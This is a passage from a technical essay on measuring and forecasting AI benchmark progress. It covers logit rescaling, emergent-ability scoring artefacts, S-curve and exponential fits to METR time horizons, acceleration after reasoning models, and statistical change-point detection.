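| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −5.2 | −2.6 | 0 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Score | 0.5% | 7% | 50% | 93% | 99.5% |
| Gain in points | | 6 | 43 | 43 | 6 |

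In the invented series, a straight line through the first two scores predicts about 13% for year three, but the score is 50%, even though the underlying rate of progress never changed. Forecasters missed the 2022 record on MATH by almost the same amount. Every S-shaped curve has a steep middle, so a large jump in percentage points does not by itself show a break.

### MATH and ARC-AGI-1 on the logit scale

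Converting the scores to logits removes the steep middle of the S-curve and makes the rates easier to compare. The table below includes only results without code for MATH, and only OpenAI's general models for ARC-AGI-1.

| Period | Scores | Logits | Points a year | Logits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, March 2021 to June 2022 | 6.9% to 50.3% | −2.60 to 0.01 | 33 | 2.0 |
| MATH, June 2022 to June 2023 | 50.3% to 69.6% | 0.01 to 0.83 | 19 | 0.8 |
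| MATH, June 2023 to September 2024 | 69.6% to about 95% | 0.83 to 2.94 | 21 | 1.8 |
| ARC-AGI-1, 2020 to May 2024 | 0% to 5% | undefined to −2.94 | 1 | undefined |
| ARC-AGI-1, May to December 2024 | 5% to 75.7% | −2.94 to 1.14 | 117 | 6.8 |

The jump on ARC-AGI-1 still appears on a logit scale, for any plausible nonzero score we assume for GPT-3. If we assume 0.1%, for example, the GPT models gained about one logit a year before o3 arrived and nearly seven a year afterwards. The two rates would be equal only if GPT-3's chance of solving a puzzle were about one in several trillion.

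The choice of axis matters much less for the other two ARC-AGI-1 trends, because most of the scores are in the middle of the range, where an S-curve is nearly straight. On the logit scale, the line through the contest records reaches o3's score in June 2025 instead of May, and the line through the two o1 scores reaches it in July instead of August. The choice of earlier systems to compare with o3 therefore matters far more than the choice of axis.

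The 2022 jump on MATH is harder to judge because there was only one record before Minerva, so there is no earlier rate to compare it with. The jump was about four times as large in logits as the forecasters had expected, and progress slowed by more than half in the following year. But a straight line in logits from the first MATH score in the table to the last gives about 38% for June 2022 and 74% for June 2023, and Minerva was only about four months ahead of it. The four scores are so far compatible with a steady S-curve, even though written steps, voting and reinforcement learning contributed at different times. Nobody could have drawn that line in 2021, because its slope was not yet known.

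The last MATH period shows the opposite problem, an acceleration that the percentage scale hid because scores had little room left below 100%. Progress was about as fast as in the year before in percentage points, but more than twice as fast in logits. The final score came from o1, the first reasoning model. The logit estimate is less precise near 100%, though, because an error of one percentage point changes the logit by about 0.2 at a score of 95%, compared with 0.04 at 50%.

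The method can fail entirely when scores are near 0%. A model that solves none of 100 puzzles may have a true success rate anywhere from zero to about 3%, and that range is infinitely wide on the logit scale. Guessing causes a similar problem at higher scores. On an exam with four options per question, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%, which is a logit of −1.1. A forecaster can correct for guessing by replacing the score p with (p − 0.25)/0.75, but models close to the guessing level then have corrected scores near zero, where the method can fail.

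### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Many benchmarks give no credit for an answer that is only partly right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this kind of scoring can make steady progress look sudden. They were responding to claims that large models have "emergent abilities", which small models lack and which could not have been predicted by extrapolating from small models.

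The arithmetic is the same as for a solution with several steps that any mistake ruins. If a model gets each of an answer's L tokens right with probability p, the chance that the whole answer is right is about pᴸ. Take a calculation with a 20-digit answer, and four models that each do somewhat better than the last, with one token per digit:

| Chance of getting each digit right | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
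|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong digits | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Chance that the whole answer is right | 0.004% | 0.08% | 1.2% | 12% |
| Expected correct answers out of 500 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 6 | 61 |

The number of wrong digits falls by two from each model to the next. But on a benchmark of 500 such questions, the first two models would probably both score zero, the third would score about 1%, and the fourth would seem to have suddenly learned arithmetic. The scoring rule and the small number of questions together cause this impression.

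Schaeffer and colleagues tested both explanations by having models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models under exact-match scoring, but the improvement was smooth when the same answers were scored by how many digits were wrong. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under exact-match scoring.

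Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns the right option the highest probability, and nothing otherwise. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers used a score based on the probability that the model assigned to each option.

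Not every jump disappears in this way. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with rules that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, began to improve only once a model's average error in predicting text fell below a threshold. The same was true of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which changes continuously.

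The cutoff for calling something a jump is also open to dispute. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench gives this series a score of 8.5, too low to count as emergence. But the gains between models are 0.7, 0.8 and 3.6 in logits, so the last gain stands out in logits as well as in percentages.

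Chance can also produce a real jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On an addition task, the models fell into separate groups, even on a continuous measure of error. If large models behave similarly, the record may jump because one training run happened to land in the better group, and no curve fitted to earlier records could predict when.

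A smooth measure is usually better to extrapolate, because it changes while the exact-match score is still zero. But someone who needs the whole number to be right gets little benefit from the third model in the table and much more from the fourth, so for them the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying improvement was gradual.

### Fitting an S-curve before its shape is known

David Owen, a researcher at Epoch AI, found in 2024 that scores are hardest to predict before the steep part of the curve. This may be because a small difference between low scores changes the forecast a lot. Suppose the record on a benchmark is 2% in one year and either 3% or 5% in the next. Extending a straight logit line for three more years gives 10% in the first case and 47% in the second. In the middle of the range, a two-point difference matters much less. If the record goes from 50% to either 60%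 or 62%, the forecasts three years later are 84% and 88%.

The ceiling is just as uncertain when the quantity has no obvious maximum, as with METR's time horizon. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that small differences in data from that part alone can lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling. METR rejected a logistic curve for this reason, and because it had seen no sign of growth slowing.

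In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* set out the opposing case. Its central model multiplies one S-curve for the base model by another for reasoning:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d) · k)

b(d) = σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

r(d) = σ(θ₁d + θ₂)

Here h is a model's time horizon and d is its release date. The base curve b covers gains from bigger models and better data, while r covers gains from training models to reason. The switch k is 1 for a reasoning model and 0 otherwise. The remaining letters are parameters fitted to the data. In this equation, the arrival of reasoning causes a level shift when k changes from 0 to 1, then a change of slope as r rises.

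Multiplying the curves lets one technology take over as another flattens. The researchers proved that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially, then more slowly each time one of its components flattens, and finally levels off. Exponential growth can therefore continue only if new techniques keep arriving. The MATH record is consistent with this, since a succession of techniques kept it close to a straight line on a logit scale.

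The researchers fitted the model to METR's results for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. An S-curve is steepest at its inflection point, halfway to its ceiling. They estimated that the base curve had passed this point on 21 November 2024 and that the reasoning curve would do so on 6 June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

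The two-curve model had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. A single S-curve did better, at 27, with an inflection point on 6 June 2025. These comparisons provide little support for a plateau, because the researchers judged each curve on the data they had used to fit it. The two-curve model also has six parameters for the trend, while METR's exponential has two. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives the short early horizons much more weight than a comparison in plain time does. The researchers acknowledged these problems and said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast.

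### What happened later in 2026

New data soon contradicted the single S-curve. GPT-5, released two months after the curve's inflection point, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so if it passes close to GPT-5, its ceiling must be below about 4.6 hours. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives that model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had revised its tasks by then, which may explain part of the amount by which this horizon exceeds the ceiling.

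The two-curve forecast has not come true so far either. METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Cotra had calculated that the exponential trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon was at least twice what that trend implied, whereas the two-curve model had put it below the trend by then.

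The exact level is much less certain than the continued growth. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The November update added much longer tasks, but their difficulty ratings are partly based on estimates of how long people would take. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing 40 hours by 2.3 gives about 17 hours, which is close to the old exponential. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

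A later slowdown could still bring the two-curve model closer to the data, but it would have to come soon. After 6 June 2026, both fitted curves are at least halfway to their ceilings, so neither can double again, and the horizon the model forecasts can never reach four times its value on that date. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the measured horizon would quadruple by mid-January 2027.

AI progress may be different on less tidy work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's measure with the horizons that OpenAI and Google found in their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than projected. METR's new tests included some that require judgment, such as designing an evaluation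 of AI. Its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results mean that the continued exponential may not apply to AI work in general, though they don't make a failed forecast about METR's software tasks correct.

### No natural unit of capability

Whether progress appears to have sped up can depend on whether it is measured in percentages, logits or hours, and it is not clear that any of these is the right scale for capability. A series that rises steadily on one scale will accelerate on another and slow down on a third. Relabelling each score with the date when the record reached it makes any rising series perfectly straight, because progress on that scale is constant by definition.

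METR's time horizon shows how much the choice of axis matters. The best measured horizon rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. This gain of 7 hours was larger than all earlier progress measured in hours, but it was only about 1.3 doublings, while going from one second to 5 hours takes about 14. Few people would say that one new version of Claude was a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI, which is a reason to prefer doublings. But that is a judgement about which scale better matches our idea of capability, and we can't confirm it from the data.

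Doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time a person needs. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If ability rose steadily across a series of models, their horizon would grow quickly through the first range and then more slowly.

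The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't use human completion times, but its units depend on the logistic function that links capability to scores. Another S-shaped function might fit the scores about as well and give different distances between models. The index also assumes that benchmarks' curves differ only in difficulty and slope. If that is wrong, a change in the mix of benchmarks could bend the trend.

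Some comparisons don't depend on the scale. The contest forecasters expected a MATH score of 52% in June 2025, and Minerva came within two points of that three years early. Stretching the score axis moves the forecast and the result together, so the three-year lead stays the same, as does the order in which models rank. But the scale does affect any forecast made by extending a straight line, because a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another.

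### A checklist for a suspected break

1. Convert the scores to logits, after correcting for guessing, and set aside any that are too close to 0% or 100% to measure well. If the models' answers are available, score them again with partial credit.
2. Compare the rate of progress before and after the jump, with at least two scores on each side. Do this on the original scale too. If the rate changes on only one of them, as it did on MATH in 2024, the series alone is weak evidence of a break.
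3. Check whether other benchmarks changed at about the same time. A rescaling can hide a bend in one series, but it is unlikely to hide bends that occur at 5% on one benchmark and 60% on another. When OpenAI announced o3, the record rose sharply on FrontierMath as well as ARC-AGI-1.
4. Look for a cause that researchers can add or remove while keeping everything else the same. The comparison of PaLM and Minerva at equal size is strong evidence for the effect of mathematical training, whatever the axis. A proposed cause should also predict where there will be little or no gain. Reinforcement learning with automatic checking, for example, should help more with mathematics than with writing style.

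## How the arrival of reasoning models changed overall capability trends

Scores on measures that combine many benchmarks also began rising faster in 2024, though the change was much less dramatic than o3's jump on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI found that the top score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizon grew about 40% faster from October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

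### A bend in the index

Epoch AI recalculated the index for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and kept the 17 that had set a record. It then fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a breakpoint. It tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using two criteria that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the bend, one by a factor of 13.5 and the stricter one by a factor of 5.7. Epoch AI also repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamples of the data, and the bent line won in 80 to 90% of them, depending on the criterion. Resampling also shows how uncertain the estimates are:

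| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the bend | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the bend | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Progress almost certainly became faster, but it is unclear from the data whether it sped up by a third or tripled. The earlier rate is especially uncertain because it depends on a few old models with few test results. Epoch AI advises caution with any score from before 2023. GPT-3.5's score, for example, has an interval from 104 to 122.

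### Why the bend comes before o1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated bend and more than three weeks after the end of the 90% interval. Taken literally, the estimate rules out reasoning models as the cause, but there are two reasons to read it more loosely.

Epoch AI's two lines had to meet, so the fit could not include a jump. If scores jumped in September 2024 and then rose faster, the fitted line would have to steepen before September to reach the higher scores. Using later data, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The reasoning line was 4.7 points higher in September 2024 and rose about 8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, it crosses the other line in early February 2024, so requiring the lines to meet could date the change seven months before any reasoning model was available.

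Non-reasoning models may also have improved faster in 2024. The best of them gained only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11 points in the year up to GPT-4.5, the last model that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning. The earlier gain may have been small only because GPT-4 was unusually far ahead and the rest of the field took a year to catch up. But if the faster rate was real, part of the speed-up began without reasoning models.

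METR's time-horizon measure fits the arrival of reasoning models better, but not perfectly. In Epoch AI's copy of the data, o1-preview had a time horizon of 22 minutes. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, held the record in October 2024 at 30 minutes. The full o1 raised the record to 39 minutes in December.

The scale of the time horizon probably did not cause the October bend. Fithian estimates that the horizon grows easily between 2 and 30 minutes, but the record horizon left that range in late 2024, just when its growth sped up. A trend that starts at the start of 2024 is more doubtful, because most of that year's growth fell within the easy range.

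### Eight curves and four measures

A line with a bend is only one of many kinds of curve that get steeper over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves on four measures. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third combined questions from several mathematics benchmarks, including the hardest level of MATH, a practice AIME and FrontierMath. The fourth used the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML V2, with a correction for guessing.

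| Curve | Value at time t | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | A separate a + bt for reasoning and other models | A jump and a new rate |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a breakpoint | A new rate if the data favour it |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
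| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Growth by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at the date t₀ |

Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation to judge how well each curve predicted scores it had not been fitted to. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted all eight curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured the errors on later models. It then added the next model and repeated the process. Epoch AI decided in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the following six months, because a shorter period would hardly test a forecast and a longer one would leave too little data.

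Separating reasoning models from other models worked best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher than the others and improved two to three times as fast. The main conclusions stayed the same when Epoch AI repeated the analysis with different selections of models, and with daily values so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

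The result is much stronger evidence against a single line than for the reasoning split. On each measure, several accelerating curves predicted about as well as the split, and removing a few data points could change which was best. These curves are similar over the recent past but give very different forecasts. The reasoning split continues at a constant rate, while the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity.

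The study also doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the change. A forecaster needs scores from at least two dates to draw a trend line for reasoning models, and the second date came only with the full o1 in December 2024. The label "reasoning" is also imprecise, because within a few months companies had begun to use more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and longer written reasoning, and the trends don't show how much each contributed.

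WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI offers two explanations. One is that companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like this benchmark's, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. The other is that there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

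If the training explanation is right, it would support the view that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration elsewhere. But Epoch AI suggested this explanation after seeing the result, and the shortage of data explains the result equally well. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than agreement among three unrelated measures would be.

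### How wrong a straight line would have been

A forecaster extrapolating from ECI scores up to September 2024 would have underestimated the progress that followed. A straight line fitted to the ten record scores from December 2021 to o1-mini rises by 8.7 points a year and predicts 142.4 for September 2025. The actual record by then was 150.0, set by GPT-5 in August. The line doesn't reach 150 until late July 2026, so progress was almost a year ahead of the forecast.

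But the result was well within the 90% prediction interval of about 133 to 152. By contrast, the 2022 record on MATH was far outside the contest forecasters' 90% interval and came three years early.

The size of the miss depends on which models the line includes. Leaving out o1-mini increases it from 7.6 points to 8.9, and starting at GPT-4 increases it to 12. A forecaster at the time would have had slightly different scores, because Epoch AI calculated these later, with more benchmark results.

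A combined measure breaks less than a single benchmark partly because one benchmark can magnify a modest gain in capability. ARC-AGI's curve, for example, is much steeper than that of the equally difficult WeirdML. Putting the forecast and the actual record into the ECI equation gives these expected scores:

| | Capability of 142.4 | Capability of 150.0 | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 44% | 59% | 15 points |
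| ARC-AGI | 35% | 72% | 38 points |

The same 7.6-point ECI error is therefore as large on ARC-AGI as the miss on MATH. It would hardly be visible on a benchmark that is much too easy or much too hard for both models.

Combining benchmarks also dilutes the effect of a technique that helps on only some of them. A series that covers several years already includes the effects of earlier techniques. In the ECI data, GPT-3.5 was 6.5 points above the fitted line and GPT-4 was 5 points above it. This scatter made the prediction interval wide enough to include GPT-5. The people who forecast MATH scores had no comparable history from which to learn that records come in jumps.

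A good forecast of the index can still be a bad forecast of a particular skill. Someone planning for AI that can do advanced mathematics would have learned little from a nearly accurate forecast of the average.

### A lasting rate or a temporary gain

By June 2026, reasoning models were about 18 ECI points above the trend line extrapolated from other models. The initial jump accounts for less than 5 of those points and the steeper slope for the rest. Long-range forecasts therefore depend mostly on whether the steeper slope continues.

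In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* argued that the faster progress that came with reasoning models probably would not last. Reinforcement learning began as a small share of the computation used to train a model, so companies could increase it greatly without raising the total much. A 30-fold increase raises the total by only 29% if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the computation, but makes the total more than 15 times as large if it starts at half. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of reinforcement learning computation, as it did for o1, progress should slow once that computation can grow only as fast as the overall budget.

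That point may have been close. In notes on its data, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for o3 used about 10% as much computation as the model's initial training on text. For xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, the estimate is between 10 and 100%. The forum post predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027, and in one of its projections the time horizon was again doubling only every seven months by the end of 2026. Even then, the gain already made would remain, since two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven makes horizons about ten times as long.

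Early evidence was mixed. Before GPT-5, there was a reasonable case that much more reinforcement learning would bring eight-hour time horizons by August 2025, according to ryan_greenblatt (2025) in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. GPT-5 reached only about 2 hours 17 minutes. The time horizon's doubling time had shortened from about 210 days historically to 135 in 2025, but there were no very large jumps.

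The trend in time horizons also looked different at an 80% success rate than at the usual 50%. A commenter on the forum post thought the 80% horizon had grown rapidly up to o3 and then returned to its old slope at a higher level, which would mean a one-time jump rather than a lasting speedup. The 50% horizon showed no such slowdown, but another commenter reported that some METR staff suspected measurement noise had inflated its latest values.

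### What the second half of 2026 showed

In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI fitted a line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that had set records between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rose 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Later scores can be checked against this trend.

| Record | Score | Trend | 90% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June | 162.5 | 162.0 | 158.9 to 166.9 |
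| GPT-6 Astra, September | 169 | 165.3 | 162.0 to 170.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 174 | 167.9 | 164.4 to 173.9 |

For most of the summer, the prediction of a slowdown looked right. No model released by late August had beaten Claude Fable 5, and the record was 2.5 points below the trend. Then, in just over two months, two models raised the record well above the trend. If progress had returned to 6 points a year in June, the record in November would have been about 165, not 174.

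The latest score, from Fable 5.2, does not establish a second acceleration. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe it as above the trend for reasoning models but only one data point. Epoch AI had recently changed how it calculates the index, which moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average. A change of that size is enough to move Fable 5.2 across the interval's upper limit.

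METR's data also show no return to the old rate, but they are harder to interpret. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The times for its long tasks were also mostly estimates, since people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more (METR, 2026). With longer tasks added in November, the doubling time was still about 3.6 months, roughly half the seven months that the forum post's slowdown projection gave for the end of the year.

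ErnestScribbler suggests that METR's doubling time may be biased, though only METR has the data to check. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would take an average expert longer than METR's figures imply. Correcting for this would lengthen the horizons of recent models most, so progress would be faster than reported.

The faster rate has therefore lasted longer than the slowdown projection implied, at least on tasks with checkable answers. The argument about reinforcement learning could still be right if another cause, such as AI's contribution to AI research, took over as the effect of reinforcement learning faded. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR investigation at Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times).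 It also found that AI's research work probably caused most of the increase.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The finding also depends on unreleased models, and Mowshowitz acknowledges that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with progress at the same rate before and after.

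## Whether statistical change-point detection can flag a break in time

Change-point detection is a family of statistical methods for deciding whether and when the pattern in a series of data changed. Factories use them to notice that a machine has drifted out of adjustment. On AI benchmarks, they can help confirm a change in the rate of progress some months after it begins, though with frequent false alarms. They can't warn of a break before it has affected a score.

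### Testing a finished series

Suppose a forecaster suspects that a series changed on a particular date, such as the release of the first reasoning model. The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, compares a single straight line through all the scores with two separate lines, one for the scores before the date and one for those after it. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain:

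F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

S is the sum of the squared differences between the scores and the single line. S₁ and S₂ are the same sums for the two separate lines. n is the number of scores, and k is 2, the number of parameters per line (height and slope). A large F is evidence of a break.

Take an invented index that rises by about 2 points a quarter until the rate doubles after quarter 4:

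| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 103 | 102 | 108 | 107 | 112 | 117 | 119 | 125 |

The line through the first four scores rises by 1.8 points a quarter and the line through the last four by 4.1. S is 26.7, S₁ is 9.8 and S₂ is 2.7, which gives an F of 2.3. With eight scores, F would have to exceed 6.9 to be significant at the 5% level, and chance alone produces a value of 2.3 or more about 22% of the time. The test therefore fails to detect a doubling of the rate, even with four scores on each side of the break and the correct date.

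The date of a break is usually unknown, but the forecaster can calculate F for every possible date and take the largest value. With at least three scores on each side, the largest F in the example is 2.7, for a break after quarter 3, which is one quarter too early. Testing many dates makes a large F more likely to occur by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. In a long series, the threshold is about 3.0 for a date fixed in advance and about 5.9 for a search through the middle 70% of the series. A forecaster who spots a jump on a chart and then tests that date against the lower threshold will report too many breaks.

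### Watching scores as they arrive

A cumulative-sum chart is better suited to monitoring, because it adds up misses that are too small to be convincing individually:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − d)

Here zₜ is the amount by which the new score exceeds the old trend, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The allowance d, usually 0.5, keeps ordinary noise from adding up. The total C never falls below zero, and the forecaster raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h.

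Suppose a long history has shown that the invented index rises by 2 points a quarter, with noise of 2 points:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 | 114 | 116 |
| Score | 103 | 102 | 108 | 107 | 112 | 117 | 119 | 125 |
| z | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 |

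A threshold of 2 gives an alarm in quarter 6, the second quarter at the new rate. A threshold of 4 gives one in quarter 7, and a threshold of 5 in quarter 8. The chart detects the break and the Chow test did not, because the chart assumes the old trend is known, while the Chow test estimates both lines from eight scores. Few AI benchmarks have a long enough history to justify that assumption.

The alarm also doesn't show what kind of break occurred. In quarter 6, the latest two scores are 2 and 5 points above the old trend, which could mean a faster rate or a single jump of about 3 points. In quarter 8, the score is 9 points above the old trend, which makes a faster rate much more likely.

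A low threshold gives early alarms but also more false ones. For an allowance of 0.5 and a lasting jump of one standard deviation, the standard approximations are:

| Threshold h | Average number of scores before a false alarm | Average number of scores needed to notice the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 336 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 930 | 10.4 |

A high threshold is practical for a factory that measures a part every few minutes, but Epoch AI's index had only 17 records in the four years to December 2025, about one every three months. At that pace, a threshold of 4 would take two years on average to detect the jump. A threshold of 2 would take about a year and produce a false alarm roughly every nine years. In practice, false alarms would be more common, because any error in the estimated slope of the old trend makes its predictions miss by more as time passes.

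Bayesian online detection produces a probability of a break instead of an alarm. It keeps track of the run length r, the number of scores since the last break, and updates the probability of every possible run length when a new score xₜ arrives:

P(rₜ = r + 1) ∝ (1 − H) × P(rₜ₋₁ = r) × p(xₜ | last r scores)

P(rₜ = 1) ∝ H × p₀(xₜ)

H is the chance, chosen in advance, that any given score starts a new run. The term p(xₜ | last r scores) is the probability of the new score if the current run continues, and p₀(xₜ) is its probability if a new run has begun. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1.

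If H is 5% and the new score is 10 times as likely under a new run as under the old one, the probability of a break rises from 5% to about a third (the odds go from 5:95 to 50:95). A second score that is also 10 times as likely under the new run raises it to 84%. But before the first of these scores arrives, the probability that the next score will start a new run is H, which the forecaster supplied.

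No other method can do better using the same scores. Two worlds could have identical scores up to today, even if a company is about to release a model that uses a new technique in only one of them. Any statistic calculated from those scores would have the same value in both worlds, so it couldn't distinguish them.

A detector can give a warning only if the break appears earlier in another series. For example, chain-of-thought prompting raised scores on GSM8K months before Minerva used it on MATH. AI companies also see their own models' scores before anyone else.

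### Detecting simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues tested a detector on simulated data with a known answer. In a typical simulation, they created 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years, and gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. Capability rose at a steady rate, then 2, 4 or 8 times as fast. The detector reconstructed capability from the scores and fitted two lines to the frontier models, with an estimated breakpoint. It flagged an acceleration if the slope ratio, the later slope divided by the earlier one, exceeded a threshold.

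Under moderate noise, the detector took two to three months to find a doubling that affected all models. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Increasing it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference.

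The detector also raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. This weakens the result on speed, because a detector that goes off easily will sometimes go off soon after a real acceleration by chance.

A high false-alarm rate also makes each alarm hard to interpret. Suppose 20 of 100 periods contain a real acceleration and the detector catches all of them. It will also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 periods, so only 40% of its alarms will be correct. Ho and colleagues describe their method as ad hoc and recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

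On real data, the detector placed a break in April 2024, when progress sped up from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year. That is a ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2, so the detector would not have raised an alarm, even though the data already included about a year of reasoning models. Adding the sparser data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7. With so few frontier models, a ratio of 1.95 is hardly different from 2, so the fixed threshold kept a fairly strong signal from raising an alarm.

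### Anthropic's slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using a similar detector in April 2026. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic uses the detector mainly to rule out that AI has crossed this threshold, since AI can't have doubled the pace of progress if progress has not sped up at all. If the detector does find a speedup, someone still has to work out the cause, which the detector can't identify.

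In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic calculated its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then fitted two lines to the company's record-setting models, placing the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The ratio of the two slopes ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

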